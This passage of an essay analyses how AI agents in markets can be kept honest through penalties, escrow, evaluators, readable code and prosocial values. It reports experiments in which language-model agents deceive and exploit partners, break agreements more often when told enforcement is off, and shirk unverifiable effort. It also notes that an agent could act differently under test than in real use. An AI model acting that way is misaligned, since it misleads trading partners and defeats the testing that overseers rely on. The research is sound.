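Both sides of the file swap can cheat, so both need a reason not to. Suppose they sign a contract under which an agent that cheats pays a penalty *F*, and that cheating is always detected. If its partner keeps the agreement, an agent earns 2 by keeping it too and 3 − *F* by cheating. If its partner cheats, the agent earns 0 by keeping the agreement and 1 − *F* by cheating. Any penalty above 1 therefore makes keeping the agreement the better choice whatever the partner does. If only a fraction *q* of cheating is detected, the penalty must be above 1/*q*.

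A deposit is a penalty paid in advance. A penalty charged only after a breach doesn't tie up the agent's money beforehand, but someone has to find the agent to collect it, and the agent must have enough money to pay.

The largest possible penalty isn't always best. Suppose the seller agrees to clean the data and then gets an offer of other work for the same hours. If the contract lets it withdraw by returning the buyer's payment of 10 and paying 5 more for the buyer's lost gain, the seller withdraws only if the other work would earn it more than 9, which is what the original trade is worth to both sides together. If withdrawing cost 60, the seller would turn down other work worth 60 to complete a trade worth 9. Sandholm and Lesser later proposed contracts of this kind for software agents, called levelled commitment contracts. Such a penalty suits an open withdrawal, but a hidden breach needs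 a larger one because it may go unnoticed.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which learning programs cooperated more once they could write formal contracts with each other.

### A mediator that plays for the agents

A third party can sometimes secure a good outcome by promising money that it never has to pay. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) describe two owners who must each choose a communication format for their negotiating agents. Both lose 2 if the formats differ. If both choose free-form language, the first owner gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose a structured format, the payoffs are reversed. A mediator promises the first owner 6 if it chooses free-form language and the second does not. Free-form language is now the first owner's best choice whatever the second does, so the second chooses it too, and the mediator pays nothing.

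This costs nothing because agreeing on free-form language was already an equilibrium. Keeping the agreement in the file swap is not an equilibrium, so the mediator would have to promise each agent at least 1 for keeping it and then pay both, which costs as much as the swap adds. Madmon and Tennenholtz also point out that decentralised systems often have no authority to enforce such payments.

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a different kind of mediator in 2009, one that neither pays nor punishes anyone. It publishes a rule, and each agent decides whether to let it make the agent's move. In the file swap, the rule would be as follows. If both agents hand over their moves, the mediator keeps the agreement for both. If only one does, the mediator cheats on that agent's behalf. Agent A's payoffs are then:

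| | B hands over its move | B keeps the agreement itself | B cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A hands over its move** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A keeps the agreement itself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A cheats** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A does at least as well by handing over its move as by cheating, and does better if B also hands over its move. The same is true for B, so both can hand over their moves and get 2 each without a deposit, a record of each other's past or a later trade. Both cheating on their own is still an equilibrium, but neither risks anything by turning to the mediator. Monderer and Tennenholtz looked for rules that even a group of agents acting together would have no reason to leave. This rule qualifies because no other pair of moves gives both agents more than 2.

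However, the mediator must control the move. It can control a bid or a payment. In an exchange of files, it would have to hold both files and check that they are genuine before releasing either. It cannot do work on the seller's behalf, such as cleaning a data set. The most it can do in that case is hold the money until it has judged the result.

### Escrow for AI agents

This is what escrow does. A seller that fails to deliver loses the price of 10, so the price acts as a deposit that the buyer provides. The deposit has to be at least 6/*q*, so escrow alone keeps the seller honest if the evaluator catches at least 60 per cent of bad work. If the evaluator catches half, the required deposit rises to 12 and the seller must add 2 from its own funds.

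Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, specify a standard form of escrow for the Ethereum blockchain. A smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain that holds and pays out money by fixed rules, takes each job through these steps:

1. The client creates the job, with a description, an expiry time and the address of a single evaluator. It names the provider then or later.
2. The client and the provider agree on a price, and the client pays it into the contract. From then on the client cannot withdraw the money by itself.
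3. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
4. The evaluator either marks the job as completed, and the contract pays the provider, or rejects it, and the contract refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the expiry time, anyone can trigger the refund.

The standard was still a draft in November 2026, but developers were already using versions of it. The docs.rs page for *erc8183 0.5.0*, a software kit, lists a contract on the main network of the Monad blockchain. In *ERC-8183*, a thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one developer reports an evaluator contract on a different live network, and a second reports running a similar system outside the blockchain since December 2025, with about 20,000 agents. These are the developers' own accounts, and they don't show how much trade passes through the contracts.

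Critics in the thread object that nothing in the standard is specific to AI agents. One argues that payment should go through unless someone challenges it, because challenges should be rare. That would make ordinary trades cheaper, but a client that failed to check the work in time would have to pay even if the work was bad.

### Who keeps the evaluator honest

Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work as it likes, and the standard includes no way to dispute its decision. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists several ways to exploit this. A provider could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it, or an attacker could fill the pool of evaluators with its own identities.

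The standard also lets the client act as its own evaluator. Once it has the cleaned data, such a client gains 5 by approving the work and 15 by rejecting it and taking its money back. The escrow has therefore replaced the seller's temptation of 6 with a larger temptation of 10 for the client. Even an outside evaluator can favour the client by doing nothing until the job expires.

One answer is that the evaluator has future business to protect. If it earns 0.2 per job and has a discount factor of 0.99, its later fees are worth 19.8. A provider that has done no work gains 10 from a false approval, so it cannot offer a large enough bribe if the evaluator would lose all its later work by accepting. On a job worth 100, the provider could offer enough. A new evaluator with no prospect of later work would accept a very small bribe.

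Another answer is to make evaluators put up deposits. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large these must be. If an attacker gains *g* from a false approval, needs *t* evaluators to approve, and each evaluator who votes falsely loses its deposit with probability *q*, then each deposit must exceed *g*/(*tq*). With one evaluator, a gain of 10 and a *q* of 0.5, the deposit must exceed 20. With three evaluators who must all approve, each deposit must exceed about 6.67, so the total must still exceed 20.

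This is the same formula as the seller's deposit, and it raises the same question of who detects the cheating. Sun and colleagues note that when work calls for judgement, there may be no evidence on which to penalise an evaluator, in which case *q* is zero and no deposit is enough. They also note that if only false approvals carry a penalty, evaluators may reject work to be safe. Their formula assumes that attackers can rely on the evaluators they bribe, which seems a sensible precaution because a smart contract could pay the bribe automatically when the approval appears.

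For some tasks, a program can check the work. Sun and colleagues ran ERC-8183 contracts on a local test network, using document tasks with exactly one right answer. When the evaluator could decide freely, the contract paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of the 16 correct ones. When a program checked the answers, the contract paid for no wrong submissions, but still for only 8 correct ones. Once the provider could start the check itself instead of waiting for the evaluator, the contract paid for all 16 correct submissions. The researchers scripted these cases, so the results show what the rules allow, not how often these outcomes occur. They suggest that escrow should let an honest provider prove its work is correct without anyone's permission.

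MPost's *Virtuals Protocol Unveils New ERC-8183 Standard To Enable Trustless Commerce* suggests that an AI system could check writing, design or research by comparing the result with the request. Sun and colleagues tested how well language models do this, using 120 answers that people had rated for helpfulness. By the researchers' standard, 48 were good enough and 72 were not. One model, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the 72 weak answers and failed to approve 19 of the 48 good ones.

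If the seller in our example faced an evaluator with these error rates, it would earn 2.6 on average by submitting bad work that cost it nothing, and 0.04 by doing the job properly. A deposit would not help, because honest sellers would lose theirs about 40 per cent of the time. These figures are too pessimistic for sellers that deliver nothing, because an empty file is easy to recognise, while many of the weak answers were only a little below the pass mark. But they may be realistic for sellers that do a mediocre job.

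Using several evaluators helps less than one might expect. If the errors of *n* evaluators have a correlation of ρ, the reliability of their average vote is that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators. At a correlation of 0.5, nine evaluators are worth 1.8. When Sun and colleagues formed majority committees of one, three, five and seven models, the typical committee approved 44 or 45 of the 72 weak answers whatever its size. This is not all due to shared errors, because five of the models approved more than half of the weak answers on their own.

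The developer of a multi-model evaluator claims in the *ERC-8183* thread that requiring three or more models to agree makes the evaluator "exponentially harder" to game. That would be true only if the models' errors were independent. In the developer's test of three models, two were almost equally strict.

People can also judge disputes. Sun and colleagues cite Kleros, a system that draws jurors in proportion to the money they have staked, so that nobody gains influence by splitting their money among many identities. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Service Plan Would Pair Escrow Payments With Human Review* (2026) reports a proposal to send disputes about work quality to human reviewers, starting with a limited trial on a test network. Human judgement is probably the best available check on subjective work, but it costs too much for a trade worth 10.

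### Courts, owners and assets

Escrow and deposits put at risk only the money that someone has already put up, while a court can also take an owner's other property if it can find the owner. Hadfield and Koh argue that markets have always depended on legal institutions of this kind. For example, a firm must register with a state to sue and be sued there, which makes others willing to sign contracts with it. AI agents have no such system of identity and registration, and Hadfield and Koh argue that they will need one.

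Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make agents accountable. The first is to register every agent that enters into contracts to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything the agent does. An owner that replaced a dishonest agent would then still owe the penalty. But the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent. Owners are giving their agents increasingly general instructions, and it is unclear how reliably they can control how the agents carry them out. They conclude that this route may need new liability rules.

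The second is to treat an agent as a legal person, like a company. Victims could sue the agent in its own name, and it would need its own assets for a court to seize. An agent that owns 5 could lose at most 5, even if every victim sued and won, so the penalty would be less than the temptation of 6. The law would therefore have to require a minimum level of assets, and honest agents would bear the cost of holding them, as they do with a deposit.

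### What contracts leave out

Critics object that enforcement is often too expensive to be a real threat. If it costs 12 to bring a case, a buyer that has lost 10 won't sue, and a seller that knows this can ignore the contract. Making the loser pay the costs helps only if the seller has the money. Smart contracts make it cheap to carry out a verdict, but somebody still has to decide the case.

Contracts are also incomplete, because nobody can describe every case in advance. A seller that agrees to remove errors from a data set, for example, might satisfy the wording of the agreement by deleting every difficult row. People who want agents to value honesty for its own sake cite a theorem about this weakness. Hadfield and Koh observe that people deal with incomplete contracts through relational contracts, which are informal, self-enforcing agreements. People can also fill the gaps with shared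 norms, but nobody yet knows how to build AI agents that do the same.

A partial contract, like a minimum standard, can still make it easier to keep sellers honest through reputation. If the contract guarantees only half the work, the minimum discount factor at which the seller stays honest in repeated trade falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. Supporters of contracts don't need to claim more, since few of them expect reputation to disappear.

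Stronger enforcement works just as well for agreements that harm outsiders. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing, but a smart contract would enforce it. In the earlier cartel example, a seller gained almost 4.5 by undercutting its partner. If each seller put up a deposit of 4.5 and lost it for charging less than 15, the cartel would hold even if neither seller cared about the future.

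## Third position: agents can trust each other if they can inspect each other's decision rules

Deposits and escrow require someone who can tell, once the work is due, whether the seller cheated. Supporters of the third position want to check the seller before the trade instead. If buyers could see how sellers make their decisions, they would pay only those that will deliver. A seller whose rule is to keep the 10 and do nothing would get no orders and earn 0, while a seller whose rule is to deliver would earn 4. A payoff-maximiser that could choose its own decision rule would therefore choose one that makes it deliver.

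### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier made this argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser takes whichever action pays it most at the time, so it breaks an agreement whenever that is profitable. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* defines a constrained maximiser as an agent that does its part of a joint plan provided it is assured that the others will do theirs. Without that assurance, it behaves like a straightforward maximiser, so it does not keep agreements with partners it expects to cheat.

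Parfit (2001) objects that an agent would gain even more by seeming trustworthy and then cheating. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" to manage this, because they cannot always hide their intentions while negotiating. As Koons (1994) puts the central argument, an agent is more likely to be taken for a constrained maximiser if it is one.

How much more likely it has to be depends on the payoffs. Take the file swap, with its payoffs of 2 each for keeping the agreement, 1 each for cheating, and 3 and 0 if only one cheats. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *c* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and keep the agreement. Let *x* be the chance that a straightforward maximiser recognises a constrained one, escapes recognition itself and exploits it. (Gauthier wrote *p* and *q* for *c* and *x*.) In all other cases both agents cheat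 and get 1. The expected payoffs are then:

$$\text{constrained: } 1 + rc - (1-r)x \qquad \text{straightforward: } 1 + 2rx$$

The constrained maximiser gets 1 more than the payoff from mutual cheating when it meets another of its kind and they recognise each other, and 1 less when a straightforward maximiser exploits it. The straightforward maximiser gets 2 more each time it exploits someone. Being constrained pays better if

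$$\frac{c}{x} > 2 + \frac{1-r}{r}$$

Gauthier set the highest payoff at 1 and the lowest at 0. If *R* is the payoff when both keep the agreement and *P* the payoff when both cheat, his general condition is

$$\frac{c}{x} > \frac{1-P}{R-P} + \frac{(1-r)P}{r(R-P)}$$

Dividing the file swap's payoffs by 3 gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If half the population is constrained, the two terms are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, so mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation.

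| Share of constrained maximisers | Ratio *c*/*x* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 101 |

Constrained agents therefore do badly when they are rare. If the ratio is 5, an owner would do better with a straightforward maximiser unless constrained agents make up more than a quarter of the population. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument works only for a single agent that joins a population of simple rule-followers. This seems right, because *r* is fixed in the formula, but in a market where every owner is choosing an agent, *r* depends on their choices. If *c* is more than twice *x*, a population of constrained maximisers is stable, but so is a population of straightforward ones. Gauthier's argument therefore shows how a trustworthy population could sustain itself, but not how it would get started.

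### Whether the agent would keep to its rule

Suppose now that the agents send their files in turn, and that the constrained maximiser goes second. Its disposition to keep agreements has already led its partner to send a file, and it would now get 3 by cheating and 2 by sending its own. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues that an agent that adopted the disposition for gain should now drop it for the same reason. A partner that foresees this will not send its file.

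Gauthier replied that an action is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. MacIntosh answers that the same problem then arises for dispositions, because once the partner has moved, the agent gains most from a disposition to cheat. Gauthier's reply works only if the agent cannot change its disposition. The agent has good reason to want a permanent disposition, since nobody would trust one it could drop. But then, in MacIntosh's view, it keeps the agreement because it can't undo its earlier choice, and it would undo it if it could.

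He prefers to think of the constrained maximiser as an agent that has come to want to keep agreements with others like itself. Such an agent maximises its utility by keeping them, so it isn't constrained. This would solve the problem, but it is in effect the fourth position.

A fixed disposition fits software better than it fits people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes conditional strategies as more convincing when the question is how to design an agent that will do well against many partners, which is the question the philosopher Peter Danielson took up. A designer only needs to know whether installing a program that sends the second file is profitable, not whether the program acts rationally when it sends it. MacIntosh's objection then applies to the owner, who may be able to replace the program once the other side has moved.

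Danielson also found a program that does better than a constrained maximiser. It keeps an agreement only with a partner that would keep it in return and would cheat if cheated. Against a partner that keeps every agreement, a constrained maximiser gets 2 in the file swap, while Danielson's reciprocal program cheats and gets 3. Readable decision rules can therefore harm an unconditionally honest agent, because its partners can see that cheating it is safe.

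### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz formalized the idea of visible decision rules in 2004, though others had studied the same setting since the 1980s. Each owner submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and makes its move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither owner could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

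The simplest cooperative example is a program that keeps the agreement if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and cheats otherwise. If both owners submit it for the file swap, each gets 2. An owner who submits anything else will be cheated and get at most 1. So two payoff-maximising owners can keep an agreement in a single trade without a deposit, an enforcer or any prospect of future trade.

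However, the exact-copy rule is fragile. If one owner adds a space to the code, the texts differ and both programs cheat. Owners would have to agree on every character beforehand, and a market with ten versions of the program would split into ten groups that could not trade with each other.

A more robust program would look at what its partner does instead of how the partner's code is written. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, built one called FairBot. They describe it in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. FairBot keeps the agreement if it finds a mathematical proof that its partner will too, and otherwise it cheats. No program can exploit it as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

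Two FairBots keep their agreement with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. This outcome is less obvious, since each will keep the agreement only if it can prove that the other will. Roughly, the theorem says that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots keep the agreement". If there were a proof of it, both FairBots would find the proof and keep the agreement, so the statement would be true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Two FairBots therefore trust each other even if their owners wrote them separately in different programming languages.

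This version of FairBot has unlimited time to search. In 2019, Andrew Critch published a version of the theorem for programs with limited resources, but proving facts about a large program is still hard.

A program could also run its partner's code to see what it does. If both programs do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on without end. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to stop the loop. With a small probability ε, the program keeps the agreement straight away, and otherwise it runs its partner's program and copies the result. At ε = 0.1, two such programs finish after ten runs on average, and both keep the agreement. A program that always cheats gets 3 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by keeping the agreement. In the file swap this works for any ε below 0.5. The method requires a program to behave the same way in a simulation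 as in a real trade. A program that could tell the difference would be able to keep the agreement in the simulation and cheat in the trade.

Under the folk theorem for program equilibria, owners in a two-player game can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its minmax payoff. The theorem doesn't require owners to be patient, but like the version for repeated trade, it allows lopsided deals and mutual cheating, so they still have to settle on a good agreement.

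### Language models that write readable strategies

In December 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could play this way (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*). They first tested how well the models understood strategic code, using 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. They asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. To make sure the models weren't relying on the programs' names, they also tested versions with the comments and class names removed, and versions with nearly all names replaced by random strings.

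The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time without the class names and 84 per cent with the random strings. Mistral Small, a weaker model, scored 40 per cent on the original code when it answered at once and 80 per cent when it reasoned step by step. The models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

An accuracy of 88 per cent would satisfy Gauthier's condition in many populations. If two constrained agents each judge the other correctly 88 per cent of the time, independently, *c* is about 0.77. A straightforward agent with the same skill would exploit a constrained one about 11 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 7.3, so constrained agents would do better once they made up 16 per cent of the population. This estimate is probably optimistic, because nobody wrote the programs in the library to fool a reader. The models are from 2025, and later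 ones may be better at both reading and disguising code.

In the second part of the study, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. They played two games:

- A prisoner's dilemma of ten rounds, with payoffs of 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual cheating and 0 for the victim.
- The Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points.

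After each match, each agent could read the code its opponent had just used and rewrite its own. A program could also read its opponent's current code while it played. Each pairing played ten matches in a row, and the researchers repeated this ten times. They told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible while defending themselves, and others to deceive their opponent where it helped.

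All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative agents, which suggests some exploitation, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe it as moderate. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the researchers' GPT-4o classification of the strategies, the deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program.

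The programs read their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which need only the record of moves, even though they knew when each match would end. So the agents came to rely mainly on how their opponent had behaved, although its full source code was available.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated how the mix of types would change if those with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over the whole population. In the prisoner's dilemma, two populations were stable, one entirely cooperative and one entirely deceptive. So readable code did not guarantee that cooperative agents would survive. The study doesn't isolate the effect of readable code, because agents that meet for ten rounds can also reward and punish each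 other. It also covers only two-player games in which the code is fully visible. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

### What a buyer could inspect

In a real market, simple published code is the easiest thing to inspect. If a developer publishes the source of a smart contract, anyone can read it and check that it matches the program on the blockchain. If a seller puts its refund rule in such a contract, the buyer can read the rule before paying. But the published code of an agent built on a language model would mostly pass messages to and from the model, while the decision to deliver or cheat would come from the model and its instructions.

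An owner could also show a buyer one program and run another. Some processors guard against this through attestation. The processor calculates and signs a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the buyer compares this with the fingerprint of a published version. The buyer has to trust the processor's maker but can confirm a match without understanding the code, so attestation could support the exact-copy rule. But owners give their agents different private instructions. If the fingerprint covers these instructions, hardly any two agents will match, and if it leaves them out, agents that match may still behave differently.

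Many agents in a market may run on the same model, and some philosophers think that this alone could justify cooperation. Suppose that in the file swap your partner makes the same choice as you with probability *k*. The expected payoff is 2*k* if you keep the agreement and 3 − 2*k* if you cheat, so keeping it looks better when *k* is above 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the counterargument that your choice doesn't cause your partner's, so you would get 1 more by cheating whatever your partner does. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and a buyer would need to know which argument its partner follows.

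An owner could go further and publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. But nobody can yet read the weights of a large model as a decision rule. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues from this that people should not rely on an AI's promise about what it will do once it is far more capable. The problem applies to an ordinary seller agent too. If the seller supplies a tool for interpreting its weights, the buyer has to trust the tool. Some agents might also be honest only with partners that can detect dishonesty, so a buyer that is poor at inspection could not assume that an agent will be honest with it just because the agent is honest with better inspectors.

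A buyer that cannot read a seller's model could test it in simulated trades. In the data-cleaning trade, the buyer needs the chance of delivery to be above two thirds. A seller that delivers less often than that has under a 4 per cent chance of passing eight independent tests in a row. A few tests can therefore be enough, but only if the agent cannot distinguish them from real orders and its owner does not change its instructions afterwards.

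Full inspection would also reveal information that owners have good reason to hide. If a buyer can see that the seller would accept any price above 6, it will offer little more than 6. An owner would therefore want to reveal only the part of its agent's decision rule that governs delivery, and would have to show that the hidden part cannot override it.

How accurate an inspection must be depends on how common honest sellers are. If half of all sellers would deliver, the buyer in the data-cleaning trade needs an inspection that judges both honest and dishonest sellers correctly 67 per cent of the time. If only a tenth would, the inspection must be right about 95 per cent of the time. To replace a record of past conduct, inspection would have to be this accurate even when agents' owners profit from misleading the inspector. Owners must also be unable to change their agents between inspection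 and delivery.

A seller's past deliveries are evidence of both its skill and its intentions, and a buyer can use them without understanding how the seller works. Someone who inspects the seller's decision rules would have to establish its skill separately, since an agent that intends to clean a data set may still do it badly. At present, inspection is most plausible for actions that simple code can carry out completely, such as releasing a payment or exchanging two files. A mediator could also handle these actions.

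## Fourth position: agents must value honesty for its own sake

Inspection works best on simple code, and contracts and deposits work only on conduct that someone can judge. A seller about to leave the market has no future trade to lose by cheating. Supporters of the fourth position conclude that incentives will always leave some cheating profitable, so agents must value honesty for its own sake.

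Economists made this argument about people long before anyone applied it to software. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen imagines a stranger asking a man the way to the railway station. The man points him to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, planning to open the letter in case it contains something valuable. Each does what suits him best, so neither can get even the simplest help from the other. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1972 that virtually every commercial transaction involves an element of trust, and he thought a lack of mutual confidence could explain much of the world's economic backwardness.

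In *Passions within Reason* (1988), Robert Frank argued that people can profit from being honest even when profit isn't their reason for it. For example, an owner who cannot watch a distant branch will want a manager who would feel guilty about stealing. A manager who is honest only when it is profitable would steal, so the owner won't hire him if she can tell the difference.

### A cost of lying

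Let *c* be the amount that the seller in the data-cleaning trade would give up to avoid breaking its word. Cheating is worth 10 − *c* to the seller, so if *c* is at least 6, it delivers even when nobody is watching, and it is still an expected-utility maximiser. If an agent refused even the tiniest risk of breaking its word, whatever it stood to gain, its preferences would violate the continuity condition, and no expected-utility formula could represent them. But a finite *c* is enough to make an agent keep its word if it exceeds what the agent could gain by cheating in any situation it will actually meet.

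A smaller cost of lying also helps, because the other safeguards can then be weaker. With a deposit and a detection probability *q*, the smallest deposit that works falls from 6/*q* to (6 − *c*)/*q*. If *q* is 0.1 and *c* is 5, the seller has to put up 10 instead of 60. In repeated trade, the patience threshold becomes (6 − *c*)/(10 − *c*), which is 0.2 instead of 0.6 with *c* = 5. The seller bears the cost of lying whether or not anyone detects the lie.

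A fixed dislike of cheating fails when the temptation is large enough. A seller that dislikes cheating as much as losing 6 would deliver on this job but cheat on one where it could save 60. An agent is safe with large orders only if its dislike of cheating grows with the stakes.

People do seem to give up money rather than lie. In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher reports earn more money. The experimenter cannot catch anyone lying, so someone who cared only about money would always report the number that pays most. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and increasing the payments changed this very little.

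The three researchers ran further experiments to find out why and concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Wanting to look honest would not restrain a seller in a trade that nobody will ever hear about, so the three-quarters figure probably overstates how honest people would be in such a trade. Misreporting a die roll also differs from breaking a promise to someone who has already paid.

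### Honesty and altruism

Sen distinguished two reasons why people act against their narrow interest. With sympathy, another person's welfare affects your own. With commitment, you choose an act even though you expect a different act to leave you better off. The seller that gives weight to the buyer's gain has sympathy, and the seller that is averse to lying is closer to Sen's commitment. Both sellers deliver in the data-cleaning trade, but they behave differently in other situations.

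If two agents swap files without having promised anything, an honest agent may send a worthless file because doing so breaks no promise. An altruistic agent that values its partner's gain as much as its own sends a genuine one. If two sellers have agreed to fix a price, an honest seller keeps the agreement, while one that cares about customers may charge less. An altruist may also lie when it thinks a lie would do more good than the truth. A buyer can plan around honesty more easily than altruism, because the buyer knows what the seller promised but may not know whom else the seller cares about.

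Altruism is more useful in cases the agreement does not cover. A seller that cared about the buyer would not delete every difficult row of a data set just because the contract's wording allowed it.

### What contracts cannot reach

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) state the fourth position mathematically in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. Their definition of a mechanism includes fines, bonuses, restrictions and recommendations. Agents may face many situations, but a mechanism can respond only to the differences between them that its rules can distinguish.

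Suppose the seller can clean the data carefully at a cost of 6 or carelessly at a cost of 2. Careful work is worth 15 to the buyer and careless work is worth 8, so the trade creates 9 in the first case and 6 in the second. If the evaluator sees the same evidence either way, the contract must set the same payment, including any fine or bonus, for both kinds of work. The seller then earns 4 more by being careless, and the trade creates 3 less than it could.

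For a mechanism *M* and a situation ω, let *W\**(ω) be the highest total payoff the agents could reach, and let *W*(*M*, ω) be the total in the best Nash equilibrium among payoff-maximisers. Huang and colleagues call the average shortfall the cooperation gap, and prove that

$$\Delta(M) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[W^*(\omega) - W(M,\omega)\right] > 0$$

for every mechanism that meets their main assumption. The assumption is that, with some positive probability, a situation arises in which no outcome with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium. This nearly states the conclusion. If the best outcome is sometimes not an equilibrium, then the best equilibrium must sometimes fall short of it.

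Two supporting results are more informative because they describe when the assumption holds. One covers cheating that leaves exactly the same evidence as honest conduct, as in the example above. The other covers cheating that an enforcer can prove, but where the largest available penalty is smaller than the gain from cheating.

The first condition is strict. Suppose the evaluator rejects careless work 11 per cent of the time and careful work 10 per cent. The deposit formula that allows for wrong verdicts then gives a minimum deposit of 4/(0.11 − 0.10) = 400. In principle this deposit would make the seller careful, so the first result no longer applies. But hardly any seller could put up 400 for a job worth 15, so the second result applies instead.

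*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) proves that without these limits, when agents can observe everything and write sufficiently rich contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest total payoff. The two theorems are compatible because they make opposite assumptions about whether contracts can cover everything that matters. The conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* is slightly more cautious than the earlier version of May 2026. It claims that no "common" mechanism can remove the loss, rather than no "realistic" one.

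The theorem also applies less to repeated trade than to contracts. A buyer may notice careless work that it can't prove to an evaluator, and take its next order elsewhere. So a seller can still lose its reputation through unverifiable cheating, which a contract can't prevent.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose that each agent maximise its own payoff plus λ times the group's total payoff. In the data-cleaning trade, a weight of 0.4 on the buyer's gain is enough to make a seller deliver, which corresponds to a λ of 2/3. For the seller to choose careful work over careless work, 4 + 9λ must be at least 8 + 6λ, so λ must be at least 4/3. Preventing carelessness takes more concern for others than preventing theft, because careless work harms the buyer less for each unit the seller saves.

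They prove that a large enough λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium if the agents know which outcome is best and any agent that left it would either lower the total or leave the total unchanged and gain nothing. If the seller had promised careful work, a cost of lying of 4 would also make it careful. So the theorem supports giving agents values of some kind, and altruism has the advantage over honesty mainly where nobody thought to ask for a promise.

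### The experiments

Huang and colleagues tested five language models in 27,000 single games. Some were prisoner's dilemmas in which each agent also chose how much effort to make, and no contract could refer to effort. The agents had no agreement in one set of runs, negotiated one that nobody would enforce in another, and negotiated one that a program enforced in a third. The table gives the percentage of these games in which the two agents reached the highest total payoff, averaged over the models.

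| Agents' instructions | No agreement | Unenforced agreement | Enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Neither goal | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Under enforced agreements, the selfish agents chose the cooperative action about 82 per cent of the time, but they often met the visible terms while putting in less effort. When the researchers removed the effort choice, the difference between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced agreements fell from about 60 percentage points to 16, small enough to be due to chance. This fits the theory well. But the researchers made agents prosocial by telling them to pursue the group's payoff, so the bottom row shows what agents with that goal achieve, not how to build agents that keep the goal under pressure.

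The middle row is more relevant to honesty. Without an agreement, four of the five models played as if they gave the other agent's payoff little or no weight. With an agreement that nobody would enforce, all five usually reached the best outcome. They behaved like agents that care about keeping their word but care little about their partner. But they may just have been following instructions, because the sample prompt in Huang and colleagues' paper tells the agent to honour its commitment.

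A smaller test suggests that this apparent honesty has a limit. The researchers gave Grok 4.1 Fast a fixed agreement and changed only what they told it about enforcement. It broke the agreement in 6 of 150 decisions when told that the agreement would be enforced, and in 41 of 150 when told that it would not. An agent that kept its word only because it valued honesty for its own sake would have broken the agreement equally often in both cases. Still, the model kept the agreement almost three quarters of the time when told there would be no enforcement.

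Huang and colleagues also had groups of five agents fish from a shared lake for up to 12 months. Groups of only prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups of only selfish agents, and their lakes lasted about four months longer. Enforced agreements did not raise the catch, partly because the agents set limits far below what the lake could sustain and seldom revised them.

### Would an AI value its promises?

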